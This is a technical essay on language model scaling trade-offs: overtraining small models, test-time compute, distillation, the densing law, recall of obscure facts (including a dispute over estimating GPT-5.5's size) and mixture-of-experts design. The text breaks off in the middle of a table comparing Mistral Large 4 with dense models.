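With 10 trillion served tokens, the best size is about 35 billion parameters, which saves 26% compared with the 70-billion-parameter model. With 100 trillion, it is about 21 billion. A tenfold increase in demand shrinks the best model by only 40% because the formula implies a minimum size. Below about 11 billion parameters, the shortfall from limited size alone exceeds Chinchilla's total shortfall, so no amount of training text would let the model match Chinchilla.

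The position of that floor is uncertain. The researcher Harm de Vries suggested that a model smaller than about 30% of the compute-optimal size could never catch up, but under the corrected formula the limit is 15% in this case. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* reports no evidence of such a threshold, since loss never stopped falling. But a smaller model's loss can keep falling towards a level that is still above the larger model's loss, so the experiment doesn't rule out a threshold.

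Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025) object in *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* that the method is impractical because a developer has to know how many tokens a model will serve before training it. This is true, but a bad forecast wastes less compute than one might expect. Suppose a developer expects to serve 10 trillion tokens and builds the 35-billion-parameter model. If demand turns out to be ten times lower, the developer has used 17% more compute than necessary, and if it is ten times higher, 32% more. Building the 70-billion-parameter model and then serving 100 trillion tokens would use about two and a half times the minimum compute.

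Parameter count is only a rough guide to the cost of use, and developers can lower that cost without making a model smaller. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B generates text faster than its Qwen3-0.6B, which has fewer than half the parameters but the same number of layers. Bian and colleagues trained more than 200 models and used the results to design a 3-billion-parameter model that processes up to 42% more tokens per second than Meta's model of the same size, with slightly better accuracy.

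### How far developers have gone

Meta's smallest Llama models show how quickly practice changed. The first 7-billion-parameter Llama trained on 1 trillion tokens, or about 140 per parameter. Llama 2 7B trained on 2 trillion, or about 290 per parameter, and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion, or about 1,900. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma 2 9B, released in 2024, trained on 8 trillion tokens, or about 890 per parameter.

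Within one family, the largest model is usually trained on the fewest tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 210 tokens per parameter and the 405-billion-parameter model on 39, so by its own scaling law it trained only the family's two smaller models past the compute-optimal point.

By the corrected formula, Llama 3 8B should have the same loss as a 34-billion-parameter model trained on 640 billion tokens. The larger model would have taken 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, less than a fifth of the compute Meta used to train the 8B. Because the 8B uses less compute per served token, it makes up for its extra training after serving about 11 trillion tokens. This estimate probably favours the small model too much, because the formula tends to exaggerate the value of very long training.

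### Reasoning and repeated attempts

A chatbot of 2023 typically answered in a few hundred tokens. A reasoning model may write many thousands before it answers, and a developer can also run the same question many times and keep the best result. Both are forms of test-time compute, which is computation used while answering. They increase T for the same number of users, which favours smaller models. A smaller model can also make more attempts for the same money, which can lead to better answers.

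If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 5%, 27 attempts give a 75% chance of at least one success. The gain is smaller when problems vary in difficulty. A model that solves half the problems 10% of the time and never solves the other half also averages 5%, but its pass@27 is only 47%.

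Roberts and colleagues included this effect in the choice of model size. They added the term G/k^γ to DeepMind's loss formula, where k is the number of attempts. Each model got as many attempts as a fixed answering budget allowed, so halving the parameters doubled k. A second version of their law predicts accuracy directly and allows for problems of varying difficulty. They fitted both versions to models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, most of them from the earlier study by Porian and colleagues, then trained new, heavily overtrained models to check the predictions. The two versions were off by 2.8% and 8.4%, and both somewhat overestimated the new models' performance.

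The table compares the best overtrained model with the best conventionally trained one. Every model had a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and an answering budget of 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, shared among its attempts. By the usual formula, the answering budget allows 27 attempts by a 37-million-parameter model or one by a 901-million-parameter model.

| Task | Overtrained: pass@k (parameters) | Conventional: pass@k (parameters) |
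|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37M) | 27.3% (455M) |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 1.4% (37M) | 0.3% (901M) |
| SciQ (science questions) | 1.2% (37M) | 0.22% (611M) |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.14% (149M) | 0.07% (611M) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84M) | 5.8% (901M) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37M) | 18.4% (901M) |
| Commonsense causes | 8.1% (37M) | 1.4% (901M) |
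| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37M) | 1.1% (901M) |

The small models outperformed the conventional ones on every task, and still did after fine-tuning on the three tasks that have training sets. After fine-tuning on SciQ, for example, an 84-million-parameter model scored 66.8% and the best conventional model 57.6%. The best 37-million-parameter models were trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter.

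The baselines were not always strong, however. At this training budget a 901-million-parameter model gets only about five tokens per parameter, a quarter of the usual recommendation, and models of that size were the baseline on five of the eight tasks. The LAMBADA result is more convincing, because the 455-million-parameter baseline had about 21 tokens per parameter and still scored little more than half as much. All the models were tiny by current standards, and several of the scores are close to zero. Pass@k also counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, so it measures usefulness only where something can pick out the right answer, such as a proof checker or a program's test suite.

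*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a small model given extra time to answer with a model 14 times larger, at equal total compute. The small model could do better, but only on problems it already solved some of the time. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model could outperform a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. In these tests a second model scored the small models' reasoning, and the best search strategy depended on the pair of models and the difficulty of the problem.

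### Where larger models pull ahead

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, argues that test-time compute helps models of intermediate skill most. A weak model mostly repeats its failures however many attempts it gets, while a strong one has little left to gain. On hard problems, a larger model is more likely to be in the intermediate range, so it should benefit more from a large amount of test-time compute.

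In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five reasoning models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, from one family that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model. They used four kinds of problem whose length they could vary, such as adding a list of numbers. The models' success rates fell roughly exponentially as the problems got longer. For addition, the smallest model's success rate fell to about a third at 26 numbers, and the largest model's at 364. Each doubling of model size raised this length by about 60%. The larger models did not need noticeably fewer tokens to reach a correct answer. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) likewise found that larger models scored higher in logic programming with reasoning of about the same length.

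An answer from the 70-billion-parameter model therefore costs about as much as 47 attempts by the smallest one. The next table compares them using the fitted lengths. The comparison assumes that the success rate starts at 100% and decays to zero, that attempts are independent, and that the user can recognise a correct answer.

| Numbers to add | 1.5B, one attempt | 1.5B, 47 attempts | 70B, one attempt |
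|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 39% | almost 100% | 93% |
| 90 | 3% | 79% | 78% |
| 200 | 0.05% | 2% | 58% |

With short lists, repeated attempts by the small model are the better use of computation. With long lists, its chance of success falls too fast for repetition to make up the difference, and matching the 70-billion-parameter model would take well over a thousand attempts. This explains how the results of studies favouring small models can hold for the tasks they tested but not for harder ones. It also agrees with the earlier finding in *Inference Scaling Laws* that the best model size grows with the computation allowed per question.

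Those comparisons count only arithmetic, which makes small models look more efficient than they are when answers are long. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in the KV cache and rereads them for each new token. Total reading therefore grows with the square of the answer's length. Larger models have larger caches, but cache size grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. According to *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-32B has 53 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B, but its cache for 32,000 tokens is only about twice as large (8 gigabytes compared with 3.5). The smaller model's cache takes up nearly three times as much memory as its parameters.

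Sadhukhan and colleagues included these memory reads in their measure of computing resources and compared Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on AIME, a mathematics competition. The 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4- and 8-billion ones with the same resources, even when these were too limited to reach 40% accuracy. Only the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models gained from reasoning for more than 10,000 tokens. Up to about 14 billion parameters, it was better to use extra resources on a larger model, and beyond that on longer reasoning or more attempts. In a second family of models, the threshold was 7 billion.

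This is good evidence against using very small models for long reasoning, but not for using models with trillions of parameters, because the thresholds are low and the largest model tested had 32 billion. The thresholds also depend on how attention is designed. The same paper proposes sparse attention, which reads only part of the cache for each token, and reports large gains in accuracy with the same computing resources.

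Evidence from the leading models is consistent with the argument. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt at a task. At these large budgets, newer models usually solved harder tasks than older ones and solved them more reliably. A test with a small budget can therefore understate the progress from one generation to the next. But the study can't isolate the effect of size, because neither company publishes its models' sizes and the newer models also had better training.

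On the evidence of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning alone is not a reason to overtrain, so the case for overtraining still rests on the cost of use. The paper fits a joint scaling law for pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which the speed of improvement during reinforcement learning depends mainly on how much text the model saw in pretraining, and larger models improve slightly faster. As total training compute grows, a larger share should go to reinforcement learning, but the best number of pretraining tokens stays close to DeepMind's recommendation.

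The benefit of longer thinking also depends on the task. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that tests models at several levels of thinking effort, going from medium to high effort helped with logical reasoning about twice as much as with questions about world knowledge. Longer thinking therefore compensates poorly for facts that a small model never stored.

### Limits of overtraining

Diminishing returns set the firmest limit. In the worked example, going from 35 to 20 billion parameters takes more than four times as much text, and the 15-billion-parameter model would need twice the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3-8B. The real returns may be worse. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* found that the loss formula overestimated the benefit of much longer training when it was fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter. As the title of *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical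 for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) indicates, a law fitted near 20 tokens per parameter is a poor guide to results at 2,000.

Overtraining can also make a model harder to adapt. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and trained them to follow instructions. Before the instruction training, versions with more pretraining were always better. Afterwards, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored 2% to 3% lower on several tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and was about as good as the one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but those had only about 430 tokens per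 parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model.

"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" argues that long pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to any change. To test this, the researchers trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on up to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Eventually this damage outweighed the benefit of the extra text.

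Later work suggests that developers can avoid much of the harm. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) traces it to the gradual lowering of the learning rate during pretraining, which makes the loss change sharply when the parameters change slightly. In four different billion-parameter models, fine-tuning in smaller steps preserved more of the original abilities for the same success on the new task. The learning rate may not explain everything, since Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models and still found that sensitivity rose with the amount of training text. But their longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, so the two accounts are compatible.

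Other remedies change the training schedule or the data. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends keeping the learning rate constant, and its tests include billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion tokens. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less damage when developers switch gradually from pretraining to fine-tuning, or keep mixing in some of the original text. In experiments by Roberts and colleagues, fine-tuning somewhat reduced the best amount of overtraining, but it remained far above DeepMind's ratio.

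The third problem directly affects the cost of use. Developers often compress a finished model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, which cuts the memory it needs to a quarter. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that this harms a model more the more text it has trained on, and harms larger models less. With strong enough compression, more training text could make the compressed model worse. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from models stored at 2, 3 and 4 bits. If this is right, an overtrained model loses part of its cost advantage, because it has to keep more bits per parameter.

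*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) attributes most of the earlier result to the learning-rate settings in those experiments rather than to the amount of training text. In openly published models, the damage from compression rose abruptly when developers lowered the learning rate, however much text the models had been trained on. If this is right, developers could make overtrained models easier to compress by changing the learning-rate schedule, without cutting the training text.

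## What smaller models can learn from larger ones, and what they cannot hold

Overtraining brings a small model closer to a larger one by giving it more text, but each further gain takes far more text than the last. Distillation gives the small model better material to learn from, the outputs of a more capable and usually larger model. Distillation and cleaner training text have helped small models catch up quickly on tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming. Small models still lag on obscure facts, and recall of these still seems to depend on the number of parameters.

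### Three ways to learn from a larger model

The simplest method uses only the teacher's written answers. A developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, often with its full reasoning, and trains the student to predict those answers token by token, as in pretraining. This works even if the developer can reach the teacher only through a paid service that returns only text. DeepSeek used this method to make the reasoning models that Laber and colleagues tested.

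A developer with full access to the teacher can also use its probabilities. Written text shows one continuation at each point, but the teacher calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose it gives 70% to "large", 20% to "big" and 10% to "huge", and the training text continues with "big". Ordinary training would push the student toward 100% for "big", while distillation pushes it toward the teacher's 70, 20 and 10. The loss is:

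distillation loss = −Σ p × ln q

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If the student gives the three words 40%, 40% and 20%, its loss is 0.986. The lowest possible loss is 0.802, which the student reaches when its probabilities match the teacher's. The difference of 0.184 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. At every token, the student therefore gets information about all the plausible alternatives as well as the word that followed. The comparison is easiest if both models have the same vocabulary, so researchers often choose them from the same model family.

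In both methods the student learns only from text it did not write, so it never practises continuing from its own mistakes, which it will have to do in use. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer. At each point in the answer, the teacher calculates its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them.

Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own attempts, but it typically gives one reward for a whole attempt, whereas a teacher gives feedback on every token. Distillation therefore needs much less computing. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Alibaba distilled its small Qwen3 models in about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning and got better results. Nvidia used more than ten specialised teachers for its flagship model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. *On-Policy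 Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes matching Qwen3's results on reasoning tests with a fraction of the computing that reinforcement learning needs.

### Synthetic and filtered text

Those savings are relative to reinforcement learning, so they don't show that the student's own attempts are better training material than the teacher's answers. This matters because a developer can generate the teacher's answers once and reuse them as synthetic data, while on-policy distillation needs new student answers throughout training.

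Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, measured how much the extra work of training a student model on its own attempts improves results. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter ones on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, changing one part of the method at a time. At their best settings, students trained on teacher-written answers averaged 73% and students trained on their own attempts averaged 72%. The way they measured the divergence between student and teacher made more difference. Averaging it over the teacher's probabilities, which penalises a student for missing anything to which the teacher gives high probability, produced scores of 71% to 73% whatever the other settings. Scores ranged from 35% to 72% when the divergence was averaged over the student's probabilities, which penalises the student for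 giving weight to outputs the teacher rates as unlikely.

Training on the student's own attempts, known as on-policy training, did help on harder versions of the arithmetic problems, but the advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning. On-policy training is also supposed to protect a model's earlier abilities, but Piskorz and colleagues found that this protection depended almost entirely on the learning rate. At the lower of two rates, scores on unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, while at the higher rate they fell by 11 to 14. A fixed set of synthetic answers is therefore good enough for many purposes.

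Synthetic text can also pass on a teacher's errors. Li took obscure questions that two models both answered wrongly and measured how often their wrong answers matched. For models from different companies, the typical rate was zero. But the wrong answers of Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 matched those of GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and models from Mistral and Alibaba 36% to 50% of the time, which suggests that Baidu trained it on text from several other models. The evidence is only suggestive because each comparison had few questions.

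Filtering improves human-written text by removing duplicates, spam and other pages from which a model learns little. The choice of text seems to matter most for small models. For example, the mathematical text that Meta added late in pretraining helped only the smaller of its two Llama 3 models.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

In pretraining, distillation competes with simply giving the student more text, and researchers had reported conflicting results. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested it systematically at Apple with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion training tokens. The students learned entirely from the teachers' probabilities. The resulting law has this form:

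L_S = L_T + M × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss on ordinary text and L_T is the teacher's. N is the student's parameter count and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The part in brackets resembles DeepMind's formula and shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. M reflects how hard the teacher is to imitate and depends on the teacher's loss and the loss the student would have reached without the teacher.

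The teacher's size doesn't appear in the law, so a large teacher and a smaller one that trained for longer are equally useful if they have the same loss. A better teacher lowers L_T but raises M, because it is harder for the student to imitate. Eventually the second effect is larger, and a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. A developer therefore can't keep improving a small model just by distilling from better and better large ones.

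With a limited amount of text or compute for the student, distillation gave a lower loss than ordinary training. With enough of either, ordinary training always caught up, although the larger the student, the longer this took. These comparisons treat the teacher as free. The full bill, using the usual approximations, is:

total compute = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

The first term is the compute for training the student (S), the second for running the teacher (T) over the student's training text, and the third for training the teacher. If an 8-billion-parameter student and a 70-billion-parameter teacher are each trained on 15 trillion tokens, training the student takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, running the teacher takes 2.1 × 10²⁴, and training the teacher takes 6.3 × 10²⁴. The total is nearly 13 times the compute for training the student alone.

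Busbridge and colleagues found that if a developer must train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training with the same total compute always gives a lower loss than distillation. Distillation is worthwhile if the teacher already exists or will have other uses, such as serving customers or teaching a whole family of models. Even then, the best teacher is often modest in size. When the researchers counted all the compute involved, the ideal teacher grew until it was slightly larger than the student and then levelled off, because running a larger one over so much text took too much compute.

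The result assumes an unlimited supply of training text. In the example above, the total compute would be enough to train the 8-billion-parameter model on 190 trillion tokens, about five times the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3. A developer who has run out of text could therefore gain from distillation even when the law favours ordinary training. The experiments also measured only loss on English web text, so they don't cover distillation of reasoning, where ordinary text is a poor substitute for a teacher's worked solutions.

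Distillation is usually a mistake when a fixed training budget must also cover training the teacher. If the main limit is the cost of running the model, it is one of the best ways to improve a small model, provided that someone has already built a better one. It does less to raise the highest capability available at any price, because the best model has no better model to learn from.

### The densing law

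*Densing* is a coinage for the growth in capability per parameter. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this growth at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. They define a model's capability density as:

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the size a reference model would need to match its test scores. A 4-billion-parameter model with a density of 3 does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model.

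To find the effective size, Xiao and colleagues trained small reference models, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a formula for their loss on the correct answers to test questions. They then used larger, finished models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into a test score. This let them work back from any model's score to a loss, and calculate how large a reference model would have to be to reach that loss after a trillion training tokens.

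Sun Maosong's team applied the method to 29 open-weight models released since early 2023, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The first Llama had a density below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B and the team's own MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The final version of the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covers 51 models released up to April 2025. Its doubling time is 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of almost 11 every year.

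Some more recent models also outperform larger ones. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* gives the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 a score of 39 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B a score of 33. But gpt-oss-120B uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, while Gemma 4 31B uses all 31 billion, so Gemma requires more computation per token.

The main objection to the densing law, which Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, is that developers can train for the tests. They excluded instruction-trained models because instruction data may resemble the test questions, but many developers now mix similar material into pretraining. If developers increasingly target the same popular tests, density will rise even if the models are no better at anything else. Xiao and colleagues recommended newly written tests and left the problem to future work.

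Parameters are also only one of the inputs. In a critique that mainly concerns another paper, Benjamin and Lawrence, two researchers who write on the forum LessWrong, ask whether the trend just reflects more and more compute going into small models. As a rough answer, the corrected DeepMind formula predicts that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3 8B, has the same loss as a 23-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. Longer training alone would therefore give it a density of 2.9. Density rose more than 30-fold between the first Llama and the best models of 2024. Longer training could explain a factor of about three, and better data, better methods and training aimed at the tests would have to explain the remaining factor of ten or more.

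Distillation contributed less to the trend than one might expect. Xiao and colleagues compared several models with the larger ones they were compressed or distilled from. Only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its parent. The others, including Meta's Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, were less dense, perhaps because they had too little training. They may still have been better than they would have been without a teacher, which the comparison doesn't test.

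### Rare facts and model size

A model can apply one method of solving equations to many problems, but it has to store the year an obscure university was founded because it can't work that out. Li argues that this puts a limit on small models that better training can't remove. Earlier experiments that Li cites found that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes.

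Picking one year out of 500 plausible ones takes about 9 bits, so the model could in principle hold nearly 1.8 billion founding years, ignoring the bits needed to record which institution each belongs to. In practice, the same parameters also have to support language and reasoning, and a model needs to see a fact many times to learn it. Li cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. The storage limit therefore supports the general argument, but tests are needed to find out how many obscure facts a model of a given size will know.

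Li's test, first published in April 2026, has 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. About 400 came from GPT-5, 557 from Wikidata and 345 from records of computer scientists, and Li added the rest by hand. An easy question asks for the capital of Portugal, and a harder one asks when National Pingtung University of Education was founded. Some of the hardest ask for a little-known scientist's research field together with a paper or co-author. Li set the levels using a sequence of six models, from Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question is assigned to the level of the first model in the sequence that can answer it, and the top level holds the questions that none of the six could answer.

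In the current version, Li fits a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Size explains 91% of the variation in scores. Reasoning before answering adds only 2.3 percentage points on average and nothing at the hardest level, as expected if a model has either stored a fact or not.

To look for progress over time, Li took 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted:

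score = b₀ + b₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + b₂ × months

If the densing law applied to these facts, the number of parameters needed for a given score would halve every 3.5 months, and scores at a fixed size would rise by 1.29 percentage points a month. Li measured a monthly gain of 0.13 points, with a 95% range from −0.04 to 0.33. Because that range includes zero, Li detected no improvement, though the data don't rule out a slow one. The top of the range would be equivalent to multiplying the number of parameters by about 1.8 each year, while the densing law implies multiplying it by almost 11.

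Scores on other tests did rise for models of a fixed size. They rose about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 0.6 on MMLU, which mixes knowledge with reasoning. The gain was only 0.03 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, although Li had SimpleQA scores for just ten models. This pattern fits the idea that developers have learned to pack more skill into each parameter but not more facts.

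Li's current scoring treats a refusal like a wrong answer, which distorts some comparisons between newer and older models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% and its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 72.6%, but at the fifth level the newer model refused 85% of questions and the older one 15%. Refusals probably don't explain why newer models show no improvement, though. The first version of the study penalised wrong answers, which favours cautious models, and it found no improvement either.

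Developers may also have had little reason to improve memory for such facts. A model learns what its training text repeats, and few customers need the founding years of small museums. The result therefore shows that nobody has yet made open-weight models better at recalling such facts, but it does not show that doing so is impossible.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The estimates for models of undisclosed size attracted the most attention in Li's study. Li extended the fitted line to these models' scores and read off a parameter count for each. The first version gave about 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

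Wrong answers lost a point, so a model that guessed badly could have a negative score at a difficulty level. According to the paper, Li had left negative scores as they were, but Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code and found that it raised them to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more. Models below a billion parameters averaged about 0.05 out of 1 when negative scores were raised to zero and −0.39 when they were not, while models above 500 billion parameters dropped only from 0.57 to 0.51.

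A change at the bottom of the scale can greatly alter the estimates at the top. Without the floor, scores rise by about 28 points for each tenfold increase in parameters instead of 15, so GPT-5.5's lead over the largest open-weight models corresponds to far fewer additional parameters. The line also fits less well, explaining 82% of the variation instead of 92%.

Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. A quarter of the questions about scientists used names that several researchers share. Another question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. Removing these questions and the floor lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. They present this figure as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices, not as the model's true size.

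Li accepted most of the criticism in a reply to the post. Li had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, without outside review, and had chosen the scoring rule that best fitted the open-weight models. The reply listed ten combinations of scoring rules and reference models, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li concluded that the method could not yet reliably measure the size of closed models. The two critics added that another penalty for wrong answers fitted the open-weight models even better but gave estimates that seemed too low to them. A good fit to models of known size therefore does not guarantee a good estimate for a larger one.

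The current version of the study drops the penalty, which makes the floor irrelevant, and removes 89 ambiguous questions. The table shows the three sets of estimates in trillions of parameters, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Model | First version | Re-analysis | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 (3.2–29) | 1.5 (0.3–8.3) | 4.7 (1.5–15.1) |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 (1.4–12.3) | 1.3 (0.2–7.6) | 2.0 (0.6–6.3) |
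| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 (1.3–12.1) | 1.1 (0.2–6.5) | 0.7 (0.2–2.4) |

Even the order of models can be misleading. The current version gives Claude Opus 4.8 only 236 billion parameters, far fewer than earlier Opus models, which Li attributes to refusals. Estimates above a trillion also depend on the very few open-weight models of that size. Kimi K2.5 has about 1 trillion parameters, according to its developer, but was estimated at 3.1 trillion in the first version and 0.7 trillion in the re-analysis. The method can suggest that GPT-5.5 probably has more than a trillion parameters, but it can't determine whether it has two trillion or ten. Estimates from prices and speeds have different weaknesses, so they are a useful check.

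The finding about progress over time held up much better. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the analysis with and without the floor, with separate baselines for each developer and model family, and without the open-weight models that Li had used to set the difficulty levels. They never found a gain close to the densing law's prediction. They also confirmed that factual recall rises steadily with the logarithm of model size. But they object to Li's claim to have falsified the densing law. Xiao and colleagues never meant the law to cover the recall of obscure facts, so both results can be true.

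### Searching instead of remembering

If small models fall behind mainly on obscure facts, a developer could give them a search engine. A founding year takes seconds to look up, and storing it in every copy of a trillion-parameter model seems wasteful. Li cites earlier research which found that search works on unpopular facts that models answer incorrectly from memory. A search can also return information newer than the training text.

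The leading models' capability doesn't seem to come from stored facts, either. In Li's test of memory for rare facts, GPT-4.1 scored 77.2% and the much more capable Claude Opus 4.7, released a year later, scored 69.8%, though refusals account for part of the gap. The more expensive "Pro" versions of OpenAI's models usually scored only about one point higher than the standard ones.

Stored knowledge helps a model know what to look up. Someone may describe symptoms without naming the disease, or a programming problem without naming the algorithm that solves it. A search engine can help if the description is good, but a model that already connects the symptoms with the disease will search better and is more likely to notice when a result is irrelevant. Difficult work often depends on many such connections at once, and the model can't check each one.

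A model also has to detect when it lacks an answer. At the three hardest levels of Li's test, when Google's smaller Gemma models failed, they gave a wrong answer instead of saying they didn't know 89% to 97% of the time. A model that confident has little to prompt a search. The figure was only 3% to 4% for the small versions of GPT-5, so the problem seems to depend more on training than on size.

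Search results can be wrong too. When Li checked little-known Wikidata entries against other websites, about 95% of founding years were right but only 25% of company headquarters were, and many of the headquarters listed were out of date. A larger model might catch some of these errors using facts learned in training, but those facts may be just as old.

Reading the results also takes computation. An 8-billion-parameter model that reads 10,000 tokens of search results uses about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, as much as a 405-billion-parameter model uses to write 200 tokens from memory. The small model probably still costs less to run, because chips process input much more efficiently than they generate output, but its advantage is far smaller than the fiftyfold difference in size.

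A small model with search is probably the better choice for finding an obscure fact that the user can specify. It is much less clear that search can replace the background knowledge a model uses to understand a problem. Li's questions don't test this, because each one names the person or place and specifies which fact is missing.

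## Models that store many parameters and use few

In a dense model, the parameter count determines both how much the model can store and how much computation each token takes. A mixture-of-experts model separates the two by using only some of its parameters for each token. All its parameters have to be in memory, but only the active parameters, those used for a given token, determine the amount of computation. The sparsity ratio is the total parameter count divided by the active count. Most large open-weight models now use a mixture-of-experts design, and so did GPT-4, according to leaks.

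### The router and the experts

A language model is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model keeps the attention part but replaces most of the feed-forward networks with a set of parallel networks, the experts, and a router that selects among them. For one token in one layer, the computation goes as follows:

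1. Attention produces a list of numbers, x, that represents the token.
2. The router, a small grid of trained parameters, turns x into one score per expert.
3. The layer selects the k experts with the highest scores and skips the others.
4. Each selected expert i processes x and produces an output, fᵢ(x).
5. The layer adds up these outputs, weighted by score: y = Σ wᵢ × fᵢ(x).

For example, if the two selected experts score 0.8 and 0.4, their weights are two-thirds and one-third. The next layer has its own router and experts, so selection starts again there. Many designs also have a shared expert that processes every token. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, and despite the name, nobody assigns subjects to the experts.

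Suppose a developer replaces a feed-forward network with 16 experts, each half its size, and uses two of them per token. By the definitions in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), the new layer does the same amount of arithmetic as the old one, apart from a little extra for the router, but stores eight times as many feed-forward parameters. The sparsity ratio of the whole model is lower than eight because every token still uses all the attention parameters. It is about 5.7 if feed-forward networks held two-thirds of the original model's parameters.

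The router may select different experts for the next token, and its selection isn't known until it runs, so all 16 experts have to stay in memory.

### The two sizes of Mistral Large 4

The French company Mistral previewed its open-weight model Mistral Large 4 on October 6, 2026. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gives it 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 52 billion active parameters for the version released later that month, which would mean 6% more computation per token. The table uses the 49 billion figure and counts only the memory for parameters.

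| | Mistral Large 4 | Dense model with 1 trillion parameters | Llama 3 405B (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 405 billion |
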